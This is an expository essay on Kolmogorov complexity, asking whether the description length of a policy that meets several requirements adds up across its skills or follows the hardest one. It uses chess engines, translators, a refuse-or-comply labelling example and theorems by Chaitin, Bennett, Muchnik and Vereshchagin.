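# Does the complexity of a multi-skill AI policy add up or follow its hardest skill?

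## Policies, requirements and description length

The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. If one program plays strong chess and also translates English into French, its shortest version might be as long as a chess program and a translation program combined, if each job needs instructions that are no use for the other. It might instead be hardly longer than the longer of the two, if the instructions for one job already contain most of what the other needs. Its length could also fall somewhere between.

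Existing software gives an upper bound on the length of each half. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs, runs a side event for engines of at most 4,096 bytes. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* puts the best two above 3000 on the Elo scale of playing strength, which is beyond grandmaster level. Ice4, a winner of the event, was rated 3041, according to Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine*. For the French half, the model card *offline_translate model bundles* lists a downloadable English–French translator at 32.3 megabytes, nearly eight thousand times the size of the chess engine. The two programs together take about 32.304 megabytes, and if the chess added no length, the total would be 32.3. When skills are this unequal, the sum and the maximum are almost the same, so the question matters little in practice. It matters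 more when the smaller skill is itself long or when there are many skills, since the sum for a thousand skills of equal length is a thousand times the maximum.

### What the program has to describe

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the rule is always a program or a neural network. For example, a chess policy takes a position and returns a move, and a translation policy takes an English sentence and returns a French one. A requirement is a condition on behaviour, and it is convenient to treat it as the set of all policies that satisfy it. The requirement "plays chess at 3000 Elo or better" is a very large set of policies that differ in style, favourite openings and inner workings. A skill is the ability to meet one requirement, which usually means reaching a set score on one task.

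The description length K(x) of a string of bits x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credit the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in the 1960s. A string of ten thousand 1s has a very short program, while a list of ten thousand coin toss results almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. A policy has to respond to inputs, so it needs the definition for functions in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

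A requirement names no particular policy, and any member of its set will do. Shen and Vereshchagin (2001), in *Logical operations and Kolmogorov complexity*, supply the definition for this case. They read a set of strings as a problem, "produce any element of this set", and take the complexity of the problem to be the complexity of its simplest element. For a requirement R, then:

K(R) = the smallest K(p) among all policies p in R.

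The extension adds little on its own, as Shen and Vereshchagin remark, but it is useful for combining problems. *Coding-Logic Correspondence* (2025) traces the combination back to Kolmogorov's "calculus of problems", in which "x and y" means the problem of solving both. Shen and Vereshchagin accept a pair of solutions, one for each problem, but a policy that must meet two requirements has to be a single program that lies in both sets. The length of the shortest such program is the joint complexity. The program has to work out which skill the current input calls for, and the part that does this is the router. Telling a chess position from an English sentence is one of the easiest routing tasks.

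Because K(R) is a minimum, the shortest joint policy need not contain the shortest chess program or the shortest translator. It can use a longer chess program that shares more with the translator. Relaxing a requirement enlarges the set of policies that meet it, which can shorten the description but never lengthen it. ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* describes a working 672-byte chess program for the Sinclair ZX81, a home computer. That is about a sixth of the space allowed to the 4,096-byte engines, and it is enough if the requirement is only to play a game of chess. "The complexity of chess" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify how well the program must play.

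The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) explains it with a sender who wants to transmit a string in as few bits as possible to a friend who already has a similar string. In the running example, K(translator|chess engine) is the fewest bits needed to turn a copy of the chess engine into a translator. If that number is close to K(translator), having the chess engine saves few bits.

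### The programming language and the limits of measurement

All these lengths depend on the programming language, but Grünwald and Vitányi show why the dependence is limited. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is n bits long. Attaching it to a LISP program that translates Java into LISP gives a LISP program for the same string. The shortest LISP program for the string is therefore at most n bits plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. The same argument applies when translating LISP into Java, so the two shortest lengths never differ by more than a constant.

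The constant can be small. The IOCCC, a contest for obfuscated C programs, hosts a 650-byte (5,200-bit) C interpreter for a minimal language called binary lambda calculus. Moving a program from that language to C adds roughly this much to its length, whatever the program does. This is about 16 per cent of the size of a 4,096-byte chess engine, but only about 0.002 per cent of the size of a 258-million-bit translator.

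The difference in description length between two languages can also be large if one of them is contrived. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make such a language by taking an ordinary one and reserving a very short code word for one long program. The string that program prints then has a very short description, and for any two strings a suitable choice of language reverses which is simpler. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights possible environments by their description length and acts to maximize expected reward. Under a badly chosen language AIXI behaves disastrously, and on a measure of intelligence built from description lengths it can score close to the minimum while any computable policy scores close to the maximum. Claims about description lengths are therefore safe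 only when those lengths are much greater than the length of a program that translates between the languages anyone would seriously use, which rules out claims about short programs.

A second limit is that no program can compute K for every string. Shen's proof is a version of an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be defined in twelve words". If a program could compute K, one could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose description length exceeds a billion bits. But this short program would itself describe that string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

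One can approximate K from above by running all short programs for a limited time, recording the length of the shortest that has printed the string so far, and then repeatedly allowing more time. The recorded length eventually falls to K, but in general one can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Shen gives Chaitin's result that any sound formal theory can prove "the complexity of this string exceeds n" only for n below some constant, which Shen roughly estimates at no more than 100,000 for natural choices. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above that, but such a theory can't prove it. Every measured length, for a chess engine or anything else, is thus only an upper bound, given by the shortest program found so far.

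### Task complexity

Kolmogorov complexity fits machine learning awkwardly, since a learned skill covers endlessly many inputs and nobody expects it to be perfect. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapt it. Their task T has four parts: a space of inputs, a space of outputs, a probability distribution over inputs, and a function that scores each pair of input and output. The score of a program is its average score over inputs drawn from the distribution. The task complexity at score d is then

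C(T at d) = the length of the shortest program whose score on T is at least d.

The complexity of a requirement is the length of the shortest program that meets it, where the requirement is the set of programs that score d or more on a task. Raising d never makes the shortest program shorter. Examples of requirements are solving 90 per cent of a distribution of chess puzzles and reaching a certain translation quality on a distribution of English sentences. If the task has no input and one correct output string, the definition reduces to ordinary Kolmogorov complexity.

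The conditional form, C(T at d | θ), allows the program to read the weights θ of a trained model as an extra input. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove, up to a small constant,

C(T at d | θ) ≤ C(T at d) ≤ C(T at d | θ) + K(θ).

Access to a pretrained model cannot increase a skill's complexity, because the program may ignore the model. Without that access, the program can include its own copy, which adds at most the model's size in bits. The gap between the two complexities can be vast, since a few kilobytes are often enough for a strong score when the program can use a pretrained language model. Those kilobytes measure only how long a program must be to get the skill out of that model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not estimate the skill's complexity without a pretrained model, because they would have to find the shortest program that works without one.

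They also had to choose a language, and chose Python with all its libraries, so library code doesn't count toward description length. They point out that one could cheat by putting the whole solution in a library and importing it. Their own most specialised import was a tool for compressing text with a language model. If a chess library were allowed too, chess would add almost nothing to the description length, and the question of whether the complexities of chess and French add up would have a trivial answer.

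### The additivity ratio

To compare cases one needs a scale with "as long as the hardest skill" at one end and "as long as all of them together" at the other. The additivity ratio does this:

(joint length − longest single length) ÷ (sum of single lengths − longest single length).

Suppose two skills need 1,000 bits each. The sum of their lengths is 2,000 and the longest single length is 1,000, so the denominator is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. If the shortest program that does both jobs has 1,000 bits, the ratio is 0. At 1,600 bits it is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6, and at 2,000 bits it is 1. A ratio above 1 means that meeting the requirements together takes more bits than meeting them separately, as can happen when they conflict. For two skills, the denominator is the length of the shorter program, so a ratio of 0.6 means that adding that program's skill to the other takes 60 per cent of the bits it needs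 alone.

The normalized compression distance, which *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes, is a better-known measure similar to the additivity ratio. It subtracts the smaller length from the joint length and divides by the larger. The two measures agree for skills of equal length but differ for the chess engine and the translator. If adding chess required no extra length, the additivity ratio would be 0, but the compression distance would still be above 0.999 because it depends on the difference in size between the two programs.

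The ratio has both weaknesses of the lengths used to compute it. The first is that a change of language can shift each length by up to 5,200 bits, which makes the ratio meaningless for 1,000-bit skills but moves it by less than 0.001 for skills of 100 million bits. The second affects skills of any size. All three lengths are upper bounds, and a ratio of upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If two skills have true lengths of 1,000 bits each and a true joint length of 1,600, a researcher who finds the best single programs but misses the shared part will report a joint length of 2,000 and a ratio of 1. Another researcher, who finds the best joint program but only single programs of 1,500 bits each, will report a ratio of 0.07.

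The answer matters to anyone who thinks shorter descriptions are more probable. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is its description length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a policy must meet a hundred requirements. Separate rules of 1,000 bits each would take 100,000 bits, while a general mechanism of 20,000 bits that needs 50 more bits per requirement would take 25,000. The weighting then favours the general mechanism by a factor of 2 to the power 75,000. With only ten requirements, the separate rules are shorter, at 10,000 bits against 20,500. If the lengths of the skills simply add, no general mechanism is shorter than the separate rules for any number of requirements, so a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to expect one. Arguments that training will produce an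 AI with one overarching goal, honest or deceptive, depend on which of these cases is real.

### Bits, parameters and steps

People often use "complexity" or "size" to mean the bits in a program, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network, or the steps a computer takes to run it, though these three quantities can change independently. Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022) reports all three for an English–Portuguese translator before and after compression. Mozilla first trained a large network, then trained a small one to imitate it, and stored the small one's parameters at 8 bits each instead of 32.

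| | Large network | Compressed network |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 798 MB | 17 MB |
| Parameters | 192.75 million | 15.7 million |
| Time on the test set, one processor core | 631 s | 17.9 s |
| Translation quality (BLEU, higher is better) | 52.5 | 50.7 |

The file shrank 47-fold and the parameter count 12-fold. Most of the difference comes from coarser storage, which uses fewer bits per parameter without changing the number of parameters. A parameter count must be multiplied by the bits per parameter to give a bound on description length. Even then the bound is loose, because the large file was 47 times longer than a program that does nearly the same job.

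In chess, computing steps can diverge widely from the other two. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a system with networks of 27.6 million parameters that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero rated 1777 when its policy network picked moves directly and 2470 when it searched ahead with 400 simulated continuations. Search needs some extra code, but the gain of almost 700 points came mainly from running the same trained system for longer. A network of 270 million parameters that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search reached 2299. Strong play no longer requires search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy output alone.

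K counts only the bits of the program and places no limit on its running time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet together they produce a large network with superhuman play. Measured by K, the network contains very little information, because a short program could recreate it by repeating the training. An even shorter program could hold the rules and search every possible game to the end. It would play perfectly, but in practice the search would take too long to produce even a first move. To get closer to what a learner with finite computing power extracts from data, Finzi and colleagues measure the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation.

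In the opening example, how much the two skills could save by sharing code depends on the time limit. Without one, strong chess needs at most the few thousand bytes of a small engine, so sharing it with a translator would save almost nothing. No comparably short program is known for French, because its vocabulary and idioms are facts about what people say, and no short list of rules generates them. If the program must answer in a fraction of a second without search, the chess half may also need many megabytes of learned weights, and the total length would then depend substantially on whether French can reuse them.

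## Upper and lower bounds, and requirements that conflict

A policy that plays chess and translates into French meets each requirement separately, so it is at least as long as the shortest policy for each one. Joint complexity is therefore at least the larger of the two single complexities, however much code the two skills share, and the additivity ratio is never below 0.

The ratio is exactly 0 when one requirement implies the other. An engine that plays at 3000 Elo satisfies "plays at 2000 Elo or better", so the weaker requirement adds no bits. Shen gives the same lower bound, up to a constant, for two strings that one program has to print, because adding a few instructions to a program that prints both makes it print only one. This bound and those below concern program length, with no limit on running time.

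### Joining two programs

The upper bound comes from placing one program after another. Chaitin (1996), in *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that for any two objects x and y

K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + c.

The proof constructs a program that consists of a short prefix, the shortest program for x, and the shortest program for y, in that order. The prefix reads and runs the first program, does the same with the second, and returns the two results as a pair. The constant c is the length of the prefix, which doesn't depend on x or y. In a version of LISP designed for such proofs, c is 432 bits, according to Chaitin's *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003). That is 53 characters and an end marker, at eight bits each. Extending the prefix to handle a third program takes another 25 characters, or 200 bits, though a loop would be shorter for a long list of programs.

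Like the extra bits needed to change languages, this constant matters only for short programs. For two 1,000-bit programs, the bound is 2,432 bits, which would give an additivity ratio of 1.43 even though nothing conflicts.

The prefix works only if the machine can detect where the first program ends and the second begins. It can't do this with plain programs, which may be any string of bits. Shen solves this by starting with a label that gives the first program's length in binary, with every digit doubled, followed by 01, a pair that never occurs among doubled digits. For a 1,000-bit program the label takes 22 bits, because 1,000 has ten binary digits. The label's length grows with the logarithm of the program's length.

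A better label could be somewhat shorter, but Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, shows by counting that some logarithmic overhead is unavoidable. There are about 2^1010 pairs of strings whose lengths add up to 1,000 bits, because there are 2^1000 ways to fill in the bits and 1,001 places to cut the result in two. Each string has a plain program about as long as itself, so the lengths of the two shortest programs add up to at most about 1,000 bits. But each pair needs a different description, so some descriptions must be about 1,010 bits long, with the extra ten bits giving the position of the cut.

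Self-delimiting programs avoid the problem. In a self-delimiting language, no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program, so the machine can detect the end of a program from the bits it has read. Chaitin introduced this restriction so that lengths would add without a logarithmic term. It makes individual programs longer, because each must encode its own end. For a typical string of 1,000 random bits, the shortest self-delimiting program is about 1,010 bits long. For programs of many thousands of bits, the choice between the two conventions hardly matters.

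### The chain rule

The sum bound takes no account of what x and y have in common. The chain rule does:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a logarithmic term.

Bauwens and Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*, credit the rule to Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin. With self-delimiting programs, supplying the shortest program for x instead of x itself reduces the error to a constant. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi explain in *Algorithmic Statistics* that x and its shortest program are not quite equivalent, because the program also reveals K(x), which no general method can compute from x. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so for million-bit objects the discrepancy is a small multiple of 20 bits.

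Suppose two outputs of 1,000 bits each begin with the same 400 random bits and continue with 600 random bits of their own. Describing the first takes 1,000 bits, and describing the second given the first takes 600 more, so the joint length is 1,600. Describing them separately takes 2,000 bits, so describing them together saves 400, which is their mutual information. The saving is the same whichever output comes first. This symmetry holds for any two objects, and Chaitin remarks that it was "not at all obvious". For two objects, the additivity ratio is 1 minus the mutual information divided by the shorter of the two separate lengths, which here is 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6.

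Half of the chain rule is easy to prove. A program for x, followed by a program that turns x into y, gives a joint program, so the joint length is at most the right-hand side. To prove the other half, Shen rules out a much shorter joint program by counting. About 2^1600 pairs have a joint description of at most 1,600 bits. Suppose x occurs in 2^b of these pairs. Given x, one can then specify y by its position among the partners of x, which takes b bits. At most 2^(1600−b) strings can have that many partners, so one can specify x by its position among those strings, which takes 1600 − b bits. The two lengths add up to 1,600 bits, and the logarithmic term covers the bits needed to state 1,600 and b.

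In the example, the mutual information is a 400-bit block that a joint program could store once, like a shared subroutine. Mutual information doesn't always correspond to such a concrete block. Chaitin considered defining it as the size of the largest subroutine that the shortest programs for x and y could share, but found that this more intuitive definition did not fit the theory well.

With three or more skills, comparing two at a time can miss the saving entirely. For example, two skills might be represented by independent random strings of 1,000 bits, and a third by a string with a 1 wherever the first two differ and a 0 elsewhere. No two of these strings have any mutual information, yet any two determine the third. The joint length is therefore 2,000 bits instead of 3,000, and the additivity ratio is (2,000 − 1,000) ÷ (3,000 − 1,000) = 0.5.

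The chain rule applies to particular outputs, but a requirement can have several solutions, and a joint policy may use a longer solution to one requirement because it shares more with the other. Suppose the shortest solution to the second requirement is 1,000 bits long, and the first requirement has two solutions. One is also 1,000 bits long but has nothing in common with the second requirement. The other is 1,100 bits long and contains the second requirement's shortest solution. Starting from the shortest solution to the first requirement gives a joint length of 2,000 bits, but the shortest joint solution is only about 1,100 bits. Adding the extra bits for the second requirement to the shortest solution for the first therefore gives only an upper bound on the joint length.

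### What the router adds

Chaitin's joint program returns a pair of results. This suits a policy with separate outputs, such as a robot that steers with one and speaks with another, since the policy can run both programs and send each result to its own output. A policy with a single output also needs a router. If the two requirements apply to different inputs, the bound becomes

joint length ≤ sum of single lengths + length of the router + a constant.

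The router for chess and French needs only a few dozen characters of code, since the usual notation for a chess position contains seven slashes and an English sentence almost never does. The sum of the two skills' complexities is therefore effectively an upper bound on the complexity of the combined policy.

When both requirements apply to the same output on the same input, the bound can fail. "Answer every question only in French" and "answer every question only in English" each have short solutions, but no policy satisfies both, so the length of the shortest joint solution is infinite by the usual convention for an empty set.

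Compatible requirements can also take far more bits to meet together than separately. Suppose a policy must answer each request on a list of 1,000 with "refuse" or "comply", and a random 500 of the requests are harmful. The first requirement is never to comply with a harmful request, and the second is never to refuse a harmless one. A policy that always refuses meets the first, and a policy that always complies meets the second. Each of these policies takes a few bits, say 10.

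A policy that meets both requirements has to refuse exactly the 500 harmful requests. Anyone with the list of requests can find the harmful ones by running the policy on each, so the policy must contain enough information to pick out those 500. There are about 2^995 ways to choose 500 requests from 1,000, and specifying one of them takes about 995 bits. A few choices have shorter descriptions, such as the first 500 on the list, but a theorem in Gács's notes implies that more than 99.9 per cent of the choices need at least 983 bits. With single lengths of 10 bits and a joint length of 995, the additivity ratio is (995 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 98.5.

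In one sense the two requirements apply to different inputs, since one restricts the answers to harmful requests and the other the answers to harmless ones. But the router needs 995 bits to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and neither trivial policy has to distinguish them. With a million requests, half of them harmful, the joint policy would be almost a million bits long, while the two single policies would be no longer than before. So no upper bound that depends only on the single policies' lengths, such as their sum or a multiple of it, can hold in general.

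The policy does not have to store the requests themselves. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, study almost the same problem, in which a program must distinguish girls' names from boys' names in a collection of n names and may give any answer for other names. In the worst case the program needs at least n bits, even with access to the collection. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh show that barely more than n bits are enough without the collection, given suitable hash functions. These functions turn each name into a few apparently random numbers, which pick out positions in a table of bits. The answer depends on whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. Each name in the collection gives one linear equation for the bits in the table, and solving the equations together fills in the table.

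### Approximate scores

Few real requirements are as strict as "never", and allowing some mistakes makes the joint policy much shorter. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* analyses the shortest description of a string when some fraction of its bits may be wrong. Here the string is the list of 1,000 labels, each marked "harmful" or "harmless". If up to 10 per cent of them may be wrong, each candidate list is close enough to about 2^469 others. About 2^531 well-chosen candidates then cover all 2^1000 possible lists, so naming one takes about 531 bits.

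The general formula for random bits with an error rate D is R(D) = H(p) − H(D), which *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) derives. R is the number of bits per label, p is the proportion of harmful requests, and H(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log (1−q), with logarithms to base 2, is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For p = 1/2, H(p) is 1, and the formula gives these lengths for 1,000 labels:

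| Wrong answers allowed | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 bits |
| 1% | 919 bits |
| 5% | 714 bits |
| 10% | 531 bits |
| 20% | 278 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

The first row has 1,000 rather than 995 because the formula leaves out small terms. The first mistakes allowed save the most bits per mistake. Allowing ten wrong answers saves about 8 bits per mistake, while going from 100 wrong answers to 200 saves about 2.5 bits for each additional mistake.

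The minimum length of a policy also depends on which mistakes it may make. In *ChainedFilter*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate the minimum length of a filter that must catch every item of one kind but may wrongly flag a fraction of the others. By their formula, a policy that must refuse all 500 harmful requests and may also refuse 50 of 500 harmless ones needs about 758 bits. A policy that may make 50 mistakes of either kind needs about 714 bits, so requiring every mistake to be a needless refusal adds about 44 bits.

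The saving is much greater when harmful requests are rare. Picking out 500 harmful requests from a million without error takes about 6,200 bits, and this figure keeps rising with the number of harmless requests. If the policy may refuse one harmless request in ten, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 1,660 bits, which hardly changes as harmless requests are added and approaches a limit of about 3.3 bits per harmful request.

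The additivity ratio also depends on how strict each requirement is by itself. Always refusing is a trivially easy way to avoid harm, but requiring the policy to comply with at least half of the harmless requests would exclude it. By the same formula, this stricter first requirement takes about 311 bits. The second requirement also takes about 311 bits if it includes refusing at least half of the harmful requests. Meeting both in full still takes 995 bits, but the additivity ratio falls from 98.5 to about 2.2. The original ratio was so high partly because a trivial policy could meet each requirement as worded.

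### Labels that follow a rule

Whether a real request is harmful is not random, so a rule that separates harmful requests from harmless ones can be much shorter than a list of labels. Gács and colleagues study two-part descriptions, in which the first part states a regularity and the second supplies the remaining details. Suppose a 200-bit rule classifies 950 of the 1,000 requests correctly. Listing the 50 exceptions takes about 282 bits, plus a few to say how many there are, so an exact policy needs about 490 bits instead of 995. If 95 per cent accuracy is enough, the policy needs only the 200-bit rule.

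The two-part method saves nothing on random labels. A description that gets 95 per cent of them right takes about 714 bits, and adding 282 bits for the exceptions brings the total back to about 996.

A rule also keeps the joint length from growing with the list of requests. If the rule is correct for every request, 200 bits are enough for a thousand requests or a billion. The joint length can still exceed the sum of the separate lengths. With trivial policies of 10 bits each and a perfect rule of 200 bits, the additivity ratio is (200 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 19. Most of the joint policy's length is the rule for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which neither trivial policy contains. This is relevant to arguments about how simple an aligned AI could be.

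## Theorems on one program that does several jobs

The chain rule concerns programs that print fixed strings, but a policy's output depends on its input. In the simplest case with inputs, a single program must turn a string a into a string c, and a string b into a string d. The shortest programs for the separate jobs have lengths K(c|a) and K(d|b), since a program can leave out anything it can compute from its input. Depending on the four strings, the shortest program for both jobs can be as long as the longer of these two, as long as their sum, or somewhere in between. No general formula gives its length in terms of the amounts of information the strings share.

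### Problems written as formulas

In Kolmogorov's calculus of problems, a logical formula stands for a problem to solve instead of a statement that is true or false. In the version that Shen and Vereshchagin use, "A → B" is the problem of finding a program that turns every solution of A into a solution of B. If A is "produce x" and B is "produce y", the shortest solution has K(y|x) bits, so conditional complexity is the complexity of an implication. Longer formulas describe more complicated jobs. Shen and Vereshchagin list the complexities of several, all up to a logarithmic term:

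| Problem | What the program must do | Length of the shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | print both strings | K(x,y) |
| x or y | print one of them, with a label to show which | the smaller of K(x) and K(y) |
| (x → y) and (y → x) | turn each string into the other | the longer of the two single jobs |
| (x or y) → z | turn either string into z | the longer of the two single jobs |
| (x → y) → y | turn any program that makes y from x into y | the smaller of K(x) and K(y) |

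The last problem has two simple solutions. The program can ignore its input and print y, or it can store x and run the input program on it.

Every length in the table depends only on the complexities of the strings and their combinations. Shen asked at a Moscow seminar in 1994 whether this was true of every such problem. Vereshchagin and Muchnik (2011) proved in *On joint conditional complexity (entropy)* that it is not true for the pair of jobs (a → c) and (b → d).

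### Converting two strings into each other

Let x and y be random strings of n bits each. One program has to return y when given x, and x when given y. Knowing one string doesn't help describe the other, so each direction alone takes n bits, and the sum of the two is 2n bits.

Bennett, Gacs and colleagues point out in *Information Distance* (1998) that n bits are enough for both. The program stores the bitwise exclusive-or (XOR) of the two strings, which has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Flipping the input's bits where the XOR has a 1 gives the other string. For example, if x is 1100 and y is 1010, the program stores 0110. Flipping the middle two bits turns 1100 into 1010 and 1010 back into 1100. The additivity ratio is 0, and the program needs no router, because it does the same thing in both directions.

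Two other n-bit programs also do the single jobs. One ignores its input and prints y, and the other ignores its input and prints x. They have nothing in common, and joining them takes 2n bits. *Conditional complexity and codes* (Muchnik, 2002) uses this example to show that two shortest programs for the same job can have no information in common, as when one prints the target and the other XORs the input with a stored string. Someone who found the two printing programs first and searched them for shared parts would wrongly conclude that the lengths of the jobs add.

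The trick also works when the strings overlap or differ in length. If x consists of random blocks u and v, and y of v and w, with all blocks equally long, a program that turns either string into the other needs only the XOR of u and w and a way to tell x from y. If x is a single block u, and y consists of two blocks v and w of the same length as u, then turning x into y takes two blocks of information and turning y into x takes one. The program stores the XOR of u and v, followed by w. Turning y into x requires only the XOR, so the program for the harder direction contains the program for the easier one.

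Bennett and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any two strings, the shortest program that converts each into the other has length

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

up to a logarithmic term. They call this length the information distance between x and y. It can't be smaller, because the program does both jobs. The surprising half is that it is never much larger, even if the strings don't divide into blocks that one could XOR. Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, gives a short proof for plain programs, in which the error is only a constant:

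1. Choose a number k and imagine a graph with a point for every string. An edge joins two strings if some program shorter than k bits turns the first into the second and another turns the second into the first.
2. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k edges meet at any one string.
3. A computer can list the edges one after another by running all these programs on all strings in parallel. It gives each new edge a colour that no earlier edge at either end has. Fewer than 2^k earlier edges meet at each end, so 2^(k+1) colours are always enough, and k + 1 bits can name any of them.
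4. The program for x and y stores the colour of the edge that joins them. When it receives one of the two strings, it rebuilds the coloured graph in the same order until an edge of the stored colour appears at that string, and then prints the string at the other end. Edges of the same colour never meet, so this must be the right edge.

If the harder direction takes 999,999 bits, k is a million and the colour has 1,000,001 bits. The instructions for rebuilding the graph add the same small amount for every pair of strings. Bauwens also considers a program that receives an extra signal showing which direction is wanted. The signal saves at most a constant number of bits.

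A similar result holds for larger sets. According to Bauwens, the shortest program that prints a whole finite set when given any one of its members is as long as the shortest program that does so for the hardest single member, up to a term logarithmic in the number of members. For example, if the set is a thousand independent random strings of n bits each, with n large, a program that is given one string needs about 999n bits to supply the other 999. A thousand separate programs, one for each starting string, would total about 999,000n bits, but a single program of about 999n bits can do all thousand jobs.

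The theorem puts no limit on a program's running time, and rebuilding the coloured graph would take impractically long even for short strings. Bennett and colleagues stress that the theorem therefore doesn't contradict the idea of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. A few lines of code can recover the primes from their product by trying every divisor, so the programs for both directions are short, but a program with a time limit may have to store one of the primes.

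### One target from two starting points

Suppose instead that a program must produce the same string z whether it receives x or y. Muchnik proved that the shortest such program has length

max{K(z|x), K(z|y)},

up to a term logarithmic in the length of the strings. For an easy example, let z consist of two random halves of n bits each, with x a copy of the first half and y a copy of the second. A program that receives x lacks the second half, and one that receives y lacks the first. Storing both halves would take 2n bits, but their XOR takes only n and turns either half into the other.

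The general proof replaces the XOR with a fingerprint, a short string computed from z. Suppose both jobs take m bits. A computer that has x can list all the strings that programs of up to m bits produce from x. This list has fewer than 2^(m+1) strings, and z is one of them. An m-bit fingerprint of z can narrow the list to a few candidates, and a logarithmic number of extra bits then picks out z. A computer that has y makes a different list, but the program can use the same fingerprint with either list because the fingerprint depends only on z.

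A badly chosen fingerprint function might give z the same value as many other strings on the list. Muchnik therefore constructs a family of functions small enough that a logarithmic number of bits can name any one of them. More than half of the functions work for z on the list from x. Otherwise, z would belong to a small set of exceptional strings, and its position in that set would describe it in fewer than m bits, which contradicts the assumption that the job takes m bits. More than half work on the list from y for the same reason, so at least one function works on both. When one job takes fewer bits than the other, the first part of the longer fingerprint is enough for the easier job.

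Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem*, describe the theorem in terms of a message. A sender who has z wants to write the shortest message from which a receiver who already has x can reconstruct z. The sender doesn't need x to write it, apart from a logarithmic amount of advice. This makes it less surprising that one message can serve two receivers with different strings. The result extends to a number of receivers that grows as a power of the length of the strings. They also prove a version with one receiver for programs with limited memory, so at least that case doesn't depend on unlimited resources.

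As Muchnik notes, the theorem on two-way conversion is a special case of Muchnik's theorem in which the target is the pair (x,y). A program that is given x is missing only y. In both theorems, all the jobs have the same target, so the program can store one description of that target and complete it using whichever input it receives.

### Two targets

A program that must produce both y and z from a single string x has to contain all the information about y and z that x lacks. The shortest such program is K(y,z|x) bits long. This length can lie anywhere between the larger of K(y|x) and K(z|x) and their sum, depending on how much information y and z share given x.

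Vereshchagin (2021), in *Information disclosure in the framework of Kolmogorov complexity*, proves that compressing together a short program for each job does not always give the shortest program that does both. For some strings x, y and z of about 8,000 bits, take any program for y and any program for z that are each within about 1,000 bits of the shortest for their own job. Even the best joint compression of these two programs is at least about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest joint program. To reach the minimum for both jobs, at least one of the single programs has to be much longer than its own job requires.

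If the inputs differ as well, the joint length can reach the full sum. Let the inputs a and b and the targets c and d be four independent random strings of n bits. A program can store both targets in 2n bits. No shorter program works, by an argument Vereshchagin calls a cut. The program and both inputs together are enough to produce both targets, so the program must contain at least K(c,d|a,b) bits, which is 2n because the strings are independent.

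The program also has to determine whether its input is a or b. Muchnik's router stores a position where the two strings differ, which takes about log n bits, and one more bit to record which string has a 1 there. For strings of a million bits, the router takes up 21 bits of a two-million-bit program. It is this short because only two inputs are possible. A policy that had to sort 1,000 requests into harmful and harmless needed 995 bits to do so.

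### Equal overlaps, unequal joint lengths

For four arbitrary strings, the joint length is at most K(c|a) + K(d|b) plus the router. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, also give lower bounds. By the chain rule, one of them amounts to

joint length ≥ K(c|a) + K(d|a,b,c).

The second term can be far smaller than K(d|b). If a, b and c together determine d, the term is close to 0, and the bound is no better than the length of the first job alone. But a program that receives only b does not have a or c. Whether it can still save bits on the second job depends on how d follows from the other strings.

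Vereshchagin and Muchnik construct two sets of four strings to show this. The complexities of the single strings, pairs, triples and all four together agree between the two sets, up to logarithmic terms. Shen and colleagues give the values:

| Strings | Complexity in both sets |
|---|---|
| a; b | 4n each |
| c; d | 3n each |
| a and b | 7n |
| any other pair | 5n |
| a, c, d; b, c, d | 6n each |
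| a, b, c; a, b, d | 7n each |
| all four | 7n |

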